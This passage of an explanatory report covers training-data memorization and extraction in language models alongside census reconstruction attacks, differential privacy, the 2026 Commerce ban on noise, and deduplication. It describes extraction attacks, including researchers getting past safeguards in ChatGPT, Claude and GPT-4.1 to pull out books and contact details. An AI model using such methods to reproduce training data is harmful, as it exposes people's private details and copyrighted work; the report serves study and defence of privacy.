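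The dispute over majority guessing in the 2010 census was also about the need for a baseline. In the Wikipedia test, predictability accounts for about a quarter of the short matches and almost none of the long ones, but the 24% figure does not identify which matching passages the model memorized.

Short private facts need a different baseline. A phone number takes up only a few tokens, but a random seven-digit number is much harder to predict than the last ten tokens of a Wikipedia sentence, so Wikipedia endings would be a poor baseline. Other numbers in the same format would be a better one, as in the exposure measure for canaries.

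### Memorized passages that nobody could extract

Cooper and colleagues' test of Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code* compared whole documents, using the most probable passage in a later book by the same author as the threshold. They tested other books in the same way. Before setting each threshold, they removed the later book's quotations from older works, since these could have been in the training data. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the later book used for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", and leaving those lines in could have made the threshold far too high.

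The resulting thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. These probabilities are small because each covers 50 tokens. A probability of 10⁻²¹ is an average of about 38% per token, and no passage of the matched book's own prose had a higher probability. By this test the model had memorized 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% of the essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Many of these passages would never appear in any realistic number of attempts, so Cooper and colleagues call memorized text "extractable" only if a user could actually obtain it.

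The exact threshold matters fairly little. Even when it is raised 100,000-fold, 46.4% of *The Hunger Games* and 28.4% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* still meet it. The choice of comparison book is a bigger uncertainty, because one book isn't enough to estimate a false-positive rate, and an author's later prose may be less predictable for reasons unrelated to training. Repetition on other websites may also explain part of the result, as with the song lyrics in the Munich case.

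## Extraction of training data from released models

In the experiments described so far, researchers had trained the models themselves or could look up the training data. Companies that sell access to chatbots rarely publish their training data or their models' weights. An outsider who extracts text that appears to be memorized from such a model therefore also has to show that the text was in its training data.

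### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

In 2021, Carlini and co-authors reported an attack on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released two years earlier. They recovered hundreds of training texts word for word, some of them rare and sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). The texts included people's contact details, as *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) notes. OpenAI had not published the training data but checked the suspected texts against it, which leaves little doubt that they came from it.

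In 2023, Nasr and co-authors recovered training texts from ChatGPT after getting past the safeguards that normally keep it from producing them. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) reprints one output, with most details masked, that contains a person's name and doctorate, followed by phone, fax and cell phone numbers. The researchers had no access to OpenAI's training data, so they searched for ChatGPT's outputs in nine terabytes of text from the web. If a long output matches a page that was online before the model's training, the model almost certainly learned it from some copy of that page. The search missed any training text that wasn't in the nine terabytes, so it gives only a minimum for how much they recovered.

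The researchers needed this collection only to prove that ChatGPT had memorized the texts. Someone who wants a person's phone number doesn't need the collection, because they can check the number by calling it. But the Hamburg Commissioner cited the collection's size as a reason to consider extraction difficult.

### Whole books

Copyright lawsuits have since shifted much of the research toward books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Cooper and co-authors got Llama 3.1 70B to output entire books almost word for word, starting from a short passage. Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the weights and run the model without the filters companies put around their chatbots.

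Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract training text from four production models, which companies run on their own servers and offer to the public. In August and September 2025, they recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had to get past safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in the other two. They then told the companies and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems after the 90 days.

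None of the four companies had published its training data, so the evidence that their models were trained on the book is the length of the matches. The percentages count only long passages that match the book almost word for word. The researchers supplied no more than a sentence or two of the 300-page novel, and a model can't produce most of the rest by chance.

With other books, most of Ahmed and colleagues' experiments recovered 10% or less of the text. They tried eleven copyrighted books, most of them chosen because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily. Claude was the exception, and they extracted at least 94% of two copyrighted books and two out-of-copyright books from it. Each *Harry Potter* figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by risk.

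These results show that production models keep more than general patterns, because general patterns alone don't contain the text of a novel. They are much weaker evidence that models retain a private person's page that appeared online once, because a famous novel is copied and quoted all over the web. The same limit applies to the song lyrics in the Munich case.

### How long a match has to be

Some reports of book extraction are also weaker than they appear. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuning production models on some books led them to reproduce up to 85–90% of other copyrighted books. People considering lawsuits asked the researcher A. Feder Cooper whether they could cite this as evidence. Cooper's reply, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (September 2026), argues that the measurement behind the figure is invalid.

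The figure counts every word of a book that falls within a match of at least five words, pooling the matches from 100 outputs for each excerpt. Many five-word phrases are common English, and the prompts contained summaries that reused some of the book's wording. In 24 of the 243 tests, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no output matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

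One of the paper's control experiments supports the objection. Output from OpenAI's GPT-4o covered 6.3% of *The Handmaid's Tale* before any fine-tuning and 19.4% after fine-tuning on artificial stories, while the longest passage it copied stayed at 18 words. The paper describes this as near-zero extraction, yet counts similar coverage in its main experiments as memorization. Cooper wanted a matched comparison with books published after the models' training, to separate memorization from predictable text. Cooper accepts the longest copied passages, one of about 460 words, as real extraction. Fine-tuning can therefore bring out memorized text, but the coverage figures don't show how much.

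Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they count a model's output as extracted training data. This threshold suits novels, but phone numbers are much shorter. A study that applies it strictly will count a phone number only if the model also reproduces enough of the surrounding text to reach 50 tokens.

### Email addresses and phone numbers

Three studies gave models the text that comes before an email address or phone number in a document and checked whether the models reproduced the address or number exactly. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) used a hand-checked sample of personal details from the Pile, the public collection on which the Pythia models trained. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026)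 used 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers from the Pile's web pages. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used web pages in 32 languages from mC4, the public training data of a family of models called mGPT.

| Study | Model | Text supplied | Email addresses completed | Phone numbers completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | up to 80 tokens | 19.6% | 4.2% |
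| Nazare and colleagues | GPT-J, 6 billion | 200 tokens | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| Nazare and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 200 tokens | 7.0% | 9.5% |
| Nazare and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 200 tokens | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| Luo and colleagues | mGPT, 13 billion | 100 tokens | 1.1% | 0.2% |

Pythia, GPT-J and mGPT were trained on public collections, so Nazare and colleagues could be sure that these details were in the training data. Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 are more widely used, but their developers have not said whether they trained on these pages. The researchers infer that they did from the attack's success. Pythia's figure for phone numbers is rough because it represents six of 142.

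Luo and colleagues doubt that results like these show memorization. They measured overlap as the longest run of characters that a personal detail shared with the prompt, divided by the detail's length. Phone numbers that the largest mGPT model completed correctly had an average overlap of 85%, compared with 18% for the others. For many of the correctly completed numbers, the prompt already contained a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two. The averages for email addresses were 90% and 50%, because an address often repeats its owner's name. When they counted only details with an overlap below 50%, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language. The models could also complete the details of people outside the training data when the overlap was high.

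This objection is serious. A model that works out an address from a name and a common format would do the same without having trained on that person's page, so the guess passes the leave-one-out comparison. But most personal addresses contain the owner's name, so a test that discards addresses with high overlap removes many that the model memorized along with those it guessed. The mGPT models also completed far fewer details than the others before the test was applied.

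Two results from Nazare and colleagues suggest that guessing doesn't explain all the completions. GPT-J completed 726 email addresses, while Qwen2.5 completed 328. Qwen2.5 is newer and slightly larger, so it should be at least as good at guessing from a name. If so, at least roughly 400 of GPT-J's completions came from its training on the Pile. The models also completed only a quarter to a third as many addresses when the researchers paraphrased the English text before each one. A paraphrase presumably still names the person and the employer, so the drop should have been much smaller if the models were merely guessing.

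Translation made less difference than paraphrasing. When Nazare and colleagues translated the text closely into French, Italian, Spanish or German, Llama 3.2 still completed 56% to 59% as many email addresses as in English, but only 14% to 29% as many phone numbers. They searched the web for a sample of the translated passages and found no copies, so the model had probably never trained on them.

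Another way to rule out clues in the prompt is to use prompts that do not target anyone. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, gave GPT-J 5,000 such prompts and collected everything in its output that looked like an email address or phone number. Models often invent such details, so the researchers counted only those that appeared both in the original emails of the energy company Enron and in the Pile's copy of them. GPT-J produced 374 different real email addresses. Some may still be chance matches, since many Enron addresses consist of a first name, a surname and the company's domain.

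In a similar test, Luo and colleagues asked the mGPT models for lists of personal email addresses and phone numbers without naming anyone. Only about 0.3% of what the largest model listed was real. Some of the output was generic, such as addresses beginning with "info@".

Evidence about named people is more limited. Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, asked Llama 3.2 about 28 public figures, including actors, chief executives and federal judges. The model always gave an exact birthday, and more than half the time it gave a consistent email address or home address. Consistent answers may still be false, because a model can repeat an invented address. Celebrities' birthdays are also on many websites, so the result doesn't carry over to private people.

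The best-supported conclusion is that models of a few billion parameters have memorized some of the contact details in their training data, and that someone who already has the surrounding page can recover them. That person could often have read the details on the page. The danger is greater when the owner has since deleted the page, or when an attacker has a copy with the details removed. None of these measurements covers the large production models behind today's chatbots.

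### Why a failed attack does not show that a model is safe

GPT-4.1's result was 4.0% because it reproduced part of the first chapter of *Harry Potter* and then refused to continue. A safeguard stopped the output at that point, so the weights may hold much more of the book or very little more. An extraction test can't distinguish a model that never memorized a text from one that memorized it but is prevented from reproducing it.

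Cooper notes that models trained to behave as assistants tend not to output training data under the standard prefix test, so an auditor who relied on that test would have considered ChatGPT safe before the 2023 attack. *LLM-PBE* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2024) concluded that newer models seemed to protect training data better than their predecessors. That may well be true for the attacks it tested, but some even newer production models reproduced whole books in 2025.

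An extraction attempt can also fail because of the prompt. When Nazare and colleagues paraphrased the original pages in their prompts, the models failed to complete most of the email addresses they had completed from the exact wording. An auditor without that wording would have missed those addresses. Cooper and colleagues treat a text that falls below their threshold as undecided because their test doesn't limit how often it misses memorized text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, a range so wide that models may have memorized many texts that no attack has found.

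### Reproduction in ordinary use

A successful attack doesn't show how often a model gives training data to people who aren't looking for it. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured this in June with three open models: Comma, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, and a Danish model built from Comma. They collected 10,000 outputs for each kind of prompt and searched each model's full training data for matching passages. The search index for OLMo 3 alone takes up 52 terabytes.

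Between 0.4% and 0.9% of outputs contained a passage of at least 50 tokens from the training data when the prompts were everyday sentences written by volunteers. The rate was 1.4% to 2.8% for prompts taken from new documents that resembled the training data, and 9.0% to 13.6% for attacks that used the opening of an actual training document as the prompt.

Most of the long passages in the attack came from documents other than the one in the prompt. Only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs correctly continued the prompt's document for its next 50 tokens. Someone trying to recover a particular page would therefore have succeeded much less often than the 9.0% to 13.6% range suggests.

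The attack rate isn't an upper limit either. When OLMo 3 received no prompt at all, 41.4% of its outputs contained a long passage from the training data. For the other models, the figure ranged from 1.9% to somewhat above the attack rate. Most of this text was harmless, such as software licenses, coding exercises and web page templates, and resembled what Carlini and co-authors had found in GPT-2's unprompted output. Repetition in the training data doesn't explain all of it, since 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs contained a long passage that occurs there only once, compared with 5.1% under attack.

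Few people send a chatbot an empty prompt, so the rates for everyday sentences are probably the closest to normal use, but they do not measure it. The sentences were not real users' questions, and none of the three models had the further training that turns a model into an assistant, which could raise or lower the rates. The 50-token minimum also excludes any phone number or address that a model reproduces without the surrounding text.

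*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) found very few contact details in a large database of facts that researchers had drawn from a frontier model. The database records a gender for 270,694 subjects but phone numbers for only two and an email address for one. It also records a religion for 81,675 subjects and a sexual orientation for 4,594, mostly people for whom this was relevant to their public role. The near-absence of contact details is mildly reassuring about what a model outputs without targeted prompting, but the database mostly describes well-known subjects and includes few private people.

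Even a very low rate of disclosure can affect many people. If one reply in a million disclosed somebody's private details, a service producing a billion replies a day would do so a thousand times a day.

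## Which protections worked for census tables

For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau replaced its 2010 safeguards with random noise added under differential privacy, after also considering swapping more households or withholding small counts. When Bureau researchers ran their reconstruction attack on 2010 data protected in different ways, only the 2020 method made the attack roughly no better than guessing. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned that method.

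### What differential privacy guarantees

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. It turns the leave-one-out comparison into a requirement on how an agency computes its statistics. As before, *D* is the full set of records, *D*₋ᵢ is the same set without person *i*, and *M* is the computation, which now has to involve chance. *M* is differentially private if, for every possible dataset, every person *i* and every set *S* of possible results,

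Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*₋ᵢ) ∈ *S*],

and if the same holds with *D* and *D*₋ᵢ exchanged. Here exp(ε) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power ε.

Epsilon therefore limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result. If ε is 0, every result is equally likely with or without the record, so the results can't depend on the data. At an ε of 0.5, a result can be at most 1.65 times as likely with the record as without it. At 1 the limit is 2.7 times, and at 10 it is about 22,000 times. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that Jane Doe's record is in the data. After seeing the published result, the observer can be at most 62% sure it is there at an ε of 0.5 and 73% sure at 1, but could be more than 99.9% sure at 10. These limits hold whatever else the observer knows and however much computing power they have.

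The guarantee doesn't stop anyone from guessing that a resident of Lincoln County, West Virginia, is White because nearly everybody there is. Christopher Kenny and co-authors predicted people's ethnicity from their surnames and from neighborhood figures protected by the 2020 method, and concluded that the method might not protect everyone. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and other researchers reply in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that such a prediction changes if the person moves across the country. The prediction depends on how names and places relate to ethnicity, and the person's own census form adds almost nothing to it.

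The simplest way to meet the definition is to add a random number to each count. One person can change a count by at most 1, so an agency can draw the number *x* from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and the density

(ε/2) × exp(−ε|*x*|).

At an ε of 0.5, this noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 2.8, and lies between −6 and 6 about 95% of the time. One man on the block in Jefferson County, Alabama, was aged 67 to 69. Suppose the agency publishes a count of 3 for men of that age. The noise must have been 2 if he answered the census and 3 if he didn't. Noise of 2 is 1.65 times as likely as noise of 3, and no other published value could favor his presence by more than that. The count is therefore only weak evidence that he lives there. In the total for a state of five million people, the same noise is an error of less than one in a million.

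Each further statistic about the same people weakens the guarantee. Two counts with an ε of 0.5 each have a combined ε of 1, and 40 such counts have a combined ε of 20. An agency therefore sets a total ε, known as a privacy budget, and divides it among its tables. The budget limits how many accurate statistics the agency can publish, which the Dinur–Nissim theorem showed is necessary to prevent reconstruction of individual records.

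### How the 2020 census added noise

The Bureau drew its 2020 noise from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution instead of a Laplace one. If one person affects *k* statistics, Laplace noise has to grow in proportion to *k* to keep the same total guarantee, while Gaussian noise only has to grow in proportion to √*k*. In return, the Bureau accepted a one-in-ten-billion chance that the limit set by ε wouldn't hold.

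Noisy counts can be negative, and the noisy counts for a county's blocks won't add up to the noisy count for the county. The Bureau's program therefore worked down from the nation to states, counties and eventually blocks. At each level it looked for whole, non-negative counts that were close to the noisy ones and added up to the counts at the level above. It kept a few figures exact, including each state's population, which determines the state's seats in the House of Representatives. Apart from those exact figures, the adjustment used only counts that already contained noise, so it didn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

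The adjustment distorts the figures, though. A true count of zero can only go up, and because the totals have to match, larger counts elsewhere have to come down. Small areas lose the most accuracy. Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 method to the 2010 census and reconstructed records from the resulting tables. In blocks with at least 1,000 residents, 76.0% of these records matched the originals on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, only 8.0% did. With the tables the Bureau published for 2010, the match rates were 91.7% and 74.0%. The distortion protects people in small blocks, but it also makes the tables unreliable for describing a particular small block.

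The formal guarantee for 2020 was weak. The Bureau set an ε of 19.61 for the redistricting tables alone, and exp(19.61) is more than 300 million. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines writes that the Bureau chose its settings to keep the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of risk, not to provide a rock-solid provable guarantee. The definition of differential privacy covers the worst case, an attacker who knows everyone else's record and combines all the noisy figures perfectly. A realistic attacker might learn far less, but with such a high ε, only a test can show that.

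### The same attack on differently protected data

The Bureau ran that test before its officials approved the settings for the detailed 2020 tables in October 2022. Its researchers protected the original 2010 records in three new ways and ran the same attack on each version. They moved 5% of housing units to a different block, to a different tract or elsewhere in the state in the first version, moved 50% in the second, and applied the 2020 method in the third. The results below are for an attacker with the commercial list of names. The most exposed group is again people who differed from their block's majority, shared their sex and age band with nobody else on the block, and lived on a block with a unique solution.

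| Protection | Reconstructed records that matched the originals | Most exposed group: matches that were correct | Most exposed group: people whose race and ethnicity the attacker got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual 2010 tables | 91.9% | 95.4% | 62% |
| 5% of households swapped | 91.1% | 98.2% | 78% |
| 50% of households swapped | 62.6% | 76.4% | 41% |
| 2020 method | 36.6% | 21.7% | 5% |
| Proportional guess | – | 20.9% | 15% |

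A trial that swapped 5% of households protected the most exposed people less than the Census Bureau's actual swapping in 2010. Unlike the 2010 swaps, the trial swaps did not target small blocks. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, 94.9% of the reconstructed records matched the originals after the trial swaps, compared with 74.0% for the actual 2010 tables.

Even when half of all households were swapped, about three-quarters of matches were still correct. As in 2010, swapping mainly protected people in the swapped households, because the other households kept their exact records. With the more accurate list, taken from the census itself, the attacker correctly inferred race and ethnicity for 47% of the most exposed group, close to the 50% of households that were not swapped.

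The 2020 method changed the counts by sex and age as well as by race. In the most exposed group, the attacker could match only 193,000 of the 908,000 people to a record, and those matches were correct about as often as a proportional guess. In the larger group of people who differed from their block's majority, the matches were correct 20.1% to 20.4% of the time, compared with 16.0% to 16.7% for guessing, so the attack may keep an advantage of about four percentage points.

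Heavy swapping was also less accurate than the 2020 method. Abowd and colleagues report that the 50% swap produced far less accurate figures on most measures, while the 5% swap was about as accurate as the published 2010 tables. The 5% swap did not protect the most exposed people, however, and even the 50% swap left many of them exposed.

The researchers tested one attack, and they worked for the agency that had chosen the 2020 method. A better attack might recover more from the noisy tables, and an ε of 19.61 is too weak a guarantee to rule that out. The conclusion that swapping fails is more certain, because one successful attack is enough to show it.

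### Withholding small counts

Suppression means leaving figures out of a table. Readers can often recover a missing small count by subtracting published figures from one another, so an agency also has to withhold other figures that would reveal it, which statisticians call complementary suppression. The 1980 census left out small counts and some whole tables but did not use complementary suppression. Abowd and colleagues write that without it, there is no provable defense against reconstructing the records of people who are unique on their block.

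The researchers applied an adapted version of the 1980 rules to the 2010 tables. Even without complementary suppression, the rules would have blanked out up to 83.8% of the cells in the four main redistricting tables. They would also have removed up to 87.7% of the redistricting tables for blocks and 38.7% of the other block tables.

States build voting districts out of census blocks. The districts must have nearly equal populations and comply with the Voting Rights Act, and the Census Bureau can't know in advance where the boundaries will run. Abowd and colleagues conclude that suppression would make it impossible to use the data for redistricting. The Bureau already knew of this problem in 1980, and it was one of the main reasons the Bureau introduced swapping in 1990. Suppression can protect people who are unique on their block when combined with complementary suppression, but it would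 leave too little block data for the census to serve one of its main legal purposes.

### The 2026 ban on noise

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order known as DAO 216-26, took effect on 4 June 2026. It applies to statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It bans noise infusion, defined as adding random values to entries in a dataset. The agencies must use coarsening first, by rounding figures, grouping categories or giving ranges. They may use suppression only when the law rules out coarsening or when coarsening would make the statistics much less accurate or usable.

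The Department's stated reasons are accuracy and trust. The order makes accurate and objective information a "primary objective". In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, published in August, the Census Bureau explains that the 2020 method had led to concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. Nick Hart (2026), who heads the data policy nonprofit Data Foundation, writes in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that one argument for the change is that users can see coarsening and suppression and allow for their effects more easily than with noise.

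Desfontaines opposes the ban but concedes that the 2020 figures were less accurate than the 2010 figures and that their errors were much more visible. But the 2010 tables also contained altered records, because the Bureau had swapped households. The Bureau now treats swapping and synthetic data as forms of noise infusion, so the order also prevents it from returning to the 2010 method.

Michael Hawes, a Bureau official and one of Abowd's co-authors, told the conference that finding the balance between accuracy and confidentiality "is inherently a policy decision." Hart argued that the choice of ε was also a policy decision, although Bureau staff had long presented it as technical. An administration can reasonably decide that accuracy matters more than it did in 2020. That decision doesn't change the finding that an attacker could infer the race and ethnicity of the most exposed people from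 the 2010 tables, and the order contains no evidence against that finding.

The order also leaves the confidentiality clause of Title 13 in force, and the Bureau's leaders told the conference that reconstruction and reidentification remain unacceptable. If the Bureau can't add noise or accept weaker confidentiality, it has to publish less detail.

### How well coarsening can protect people

The results from Abowd and colleagues suggest that coarsening, or publishing figures only for larger areas, would help, since the 2010 tables rarely had a unique solution in the largest blocks. They did not test it as a replacement for the 2020 method, so there is no figure to compare with the 76.4% and 21.7% in the trial. Coarsening would also remove the block figures that redistricting requires.

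Rounding preserves more geographic detail, but it also introduces errors. Rounding to the nearest ten causes a typical error of about 2.9, almost the same as Laplace noise with an ε of 0.5. Users know that the true count is within 5 of the published one, but rounding has no comparable privacy guarantee. If an attacker knows that 14 people on a block have some attribute and wants to know about a fifteenth, a published figure of 10 means that this person doesn't have it, and a figure of 20 means that they do. The Dinur–Nissim theorem also applies to rounded figures, because it depends only on the size of the errors, not on whether they are random.

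Grouping can fail even when no published total covers a single person or business. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, an open letter signed by other privacy researchers, describes a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To avoid publishing any company's number of employees, the agency gives only totals for pairs of companies. Suppose these totals include the following:

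north brewery + north bottler = 17

north bottler + south bottler = 13

north brewery + south bottler = 20

The second pair are the county's only bottlers, and the third pair are its only publicly owned beer businesses. Adding the first and third totals and subtracting the second gives 24, which is twice the north brewery's workforce, so the brewery has 12 employees. An agency that relies on grouping has to check every combination of its published totals for such leaks, just as it has to check whether someone could recover a suppressed figure by subtraction.

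According to Hart, the Bureau's rules still permit one random method, probabilistic rounding, for some products. A count of 7, for example, might have a 70% chance of being rounded up to 10 and a 30% chance of being rounded down to 0. Officials must approve the method for each product, and the rules exclude it from the 2030 census.

### Objections and the Bureau's plans

Data users mostly object to losing local detail. APDU, an association of public data users, points out in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that 33 Kansas counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, so even county figures may be hard to publish there. Schools that plan with children's ages in single years may get only five- or ten-year bands. APDU also argues that the order doesn't guarantee more accurate statistics, because modern methods are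 often more accurate than rounding. It reports that even critics of the 2020 method worry about the ban.

Other objections concern how and why the Department made the decision. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) notes that the order took effect immediately, without public comment. Dwork and the other signatories argue that the motive is political. They quote the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, which complained that differential privacy makes it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asks about citizenship. Bureau officials denied any political aim, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The motive matters for public trust in the census but doesn't affect whether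 coarsened tables resist reconstruction.

Accounts of the August conference conflict on how much data will disappear. Hart reports that the Bureau's leaders said they were not discontinuing any product. Talking Points Memo, citing notes by people who attended, reports that officials confirmed they would stop publishing entire data sets. In both accounts, small areas and small groups are likely to lose the most.

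The Bureau's August plan does not change published products, including the 2020 census. The Bureau intends to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and ask for public comment, which Hart expects to inform decisions in 2028. The American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly survey of subjects such as income and housing, will move to the new methods gradually and comply fully by 2029. Some employment statistics will keep their noise for now because agreements with the states that supply the data require it. As of August, Hart said the Bureau had yet to settle how to assess disclosure risk under coarsening and suppression, among other matters.

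The order has delayed one major release. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) said it had no release date for the survey's 2025 one-year estimates while it looked for methods that complied with the order. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations, protested to the Commerce Secretary in September. The estimates came out on 29 October, and CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) describes them as the survey's first release under the new policy. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release the survey's five-year estimates, which cover smaller areas, in January 2027.

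## Removing duplicates from the training data

The Census Bureau protected people by altering its tables or the data behind them. A model's developer can alter the training data, most easily by deleting repeated text. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, calls this standard practice. Deduplication makes training more efficient, and developers also rely on it for privacy, because models are much more likely to memorize text that appears many times.

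### How developers find duplicates

C4, a widely used collection of web text, has about 360 million documents. Checking every pair for duplicates would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes two much faster methods.

To find long exact matches, a program joins all the documents into one string and sorts all the endings of that string alphabetically. The endings of "banana", for example, sort into a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. Endings that start the same way, such as "ana" and "anana", are next to each other, so a single pass down the list finds every repeated passage. If two documents share a run of at least 50 tokens, the program deletes it from one of them.

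To find documents that are nearly the same, a program compares the sets of five-token sequences they contain:

J = (number of sequences in both documents) / (number of sequences in either document)

Calculating J for every pair would be too slow, so the program gives each document a fingerprint. It turns every sequence into an effectively random number and keeps the smallest. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability J, because any sequence in either document is equally likely to produce it, and the numbers agree only if both documents contain that sequence. Lee and colleagues used fingerprints of 9,000 numbers in 450 groups of 20, and looked more closely at any two documents that agreed on a whole group. The probability of that is

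1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰,

which is over 99% when J is 0.8, about 30% when it is 0.7 and under 2% when it is 0.6. They then treated a pair as duplicates if changing less than a fifth of the tokens would turn one document into the other.

Both methods look for long stretches of shared text. A name and a phone number take up far fewer than 50 tokens, so a phone number that appears on twenty differently worded pages stays on all twenty.

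### How much less the models copy

Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, even though its creators had already removed repeated paragraphs. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the original collection and on two deduplicated versions, then generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.9% of the output tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from C4. Deduplication by exact matching lowered this to 0.14%, and fingerprint matching lowered it to 0.19%, at least a tenfold reduction. After a second pass, the reduction was six- to ninefold. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text about as well as the original model, and sometimes better.

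In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models with up to 1.5 billion parameters generated a text with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often, on average, as a text with one copy. If output were proportional to the number of copies, the difference would be only tenfold. Deleting nine of the ten copies therefore reduces the expected output of that text about a thousandfold. The researchers could not explain why the relationship is so steep.

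They also took a million samples from each of two models that Lee and colleagues had trained. The model trained on the original data reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from it. The model trained after duplicates were removed by exact matching reproduced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

### Texts that appear only once

Deduplication always leaves one copy, so it doesn't protect people whose text appears only once. It even works slightly against them, because removing duplicates makes their text a larger share of the training data. In C4, exact matching removed about 7% of the tokens, which raised the share of the remaining text by about 8%.

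Kandpal and colleagues' results show how an average can hide the texts that remain exposed. Their membership tests did little better than guessing across all the copied passages that occurred once in the training data. But when they set the strongest test to wrongly flag only one in 1,000 new passages, it still identified about 10% of the passages that occurred once, a hundred times the false-alarm rate. Deduplication also barely weakened this test. Given one passage the model had copied and one new one, the test ranked the pair correctly 88% of the time before deduplication and 87% afterward. Kandpal and colleagues suspect that the few passages a deduplicated model still copies are unusual in some way that makes them easier to recognize.

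The 2010 census had the same problem, because the attack was only slightly better than guessing on average, which hid how accurate it was for people who differed from their neighbors. Deduplication helps only people whose text is repeated, just as swapping protected only the households it moved. A twentyfold fall in copying is therefore weak evidence about any particular person, even though it is good evidence about the average passage. But the comparison is incomplete, because Abowd and colleagues knew whose records they had reconstructed, while Lee and colleagues did not separate phone numbers from stock phrases in the copied text, much of which was harmless.

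Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, studied texts that appear only once in deduplicated training data. They used two open models, with one and seven billion parameters, whose developers had saved copies throughout training. They chose texts that a compression program could not shrink much, since these are more likely to contain specific information, and tested how closely each model's continuations matched the originals at different stages of training. The models had not memorized the vast majority of these texts. Some of the memorized texts remained memorized much later in training, and others seemed to be forgotten but later came back, although the model never trained on them again. Small random changes to the weights could also bring back a text that the model had seemed to forget, so testing only the finished model can miss some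 memorized texts.

Some of these texts may not have been unique. Two of the examples Duan and colleagues print, a chatroom program's automatic reply and a blog's legal disclaimer, are kinds of text that usually exist in many slightly different versions. The researchers repeated the analysis after removing texts that shared a run of 30 tokens with another document, but this would not remove a version with a change every few words. Barmina and colleagues provide better evidence that models can memorize unique text, because they found that the Comma model, without a prompt, sometimes reproduced long passages that occur only once in its training data. But they also counted only exact matches, so near-copies could explain some of these cases.

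In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026), researchers removed documents with a J of at least 0.8, then trained a classifier to predict which of the remaining sequences a model would memorize. A developer could use these predictions to decide which texts to inspect by hand, but this would not help anyone whose text ranked below the cutoff for inspection.

### Near-copies that survive matching

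A few scattered changes are enough to defeat both matching methods. A document of 100 tokens contains 96 five-token sequences. Changing ten well-spaced tokens breaks 50 of them, so the two versions share 46 sequences out of 146, and J is about 0.32. The fingerprints would almost never match on a whole group, and the changes leave no run of 50 tokens intact.

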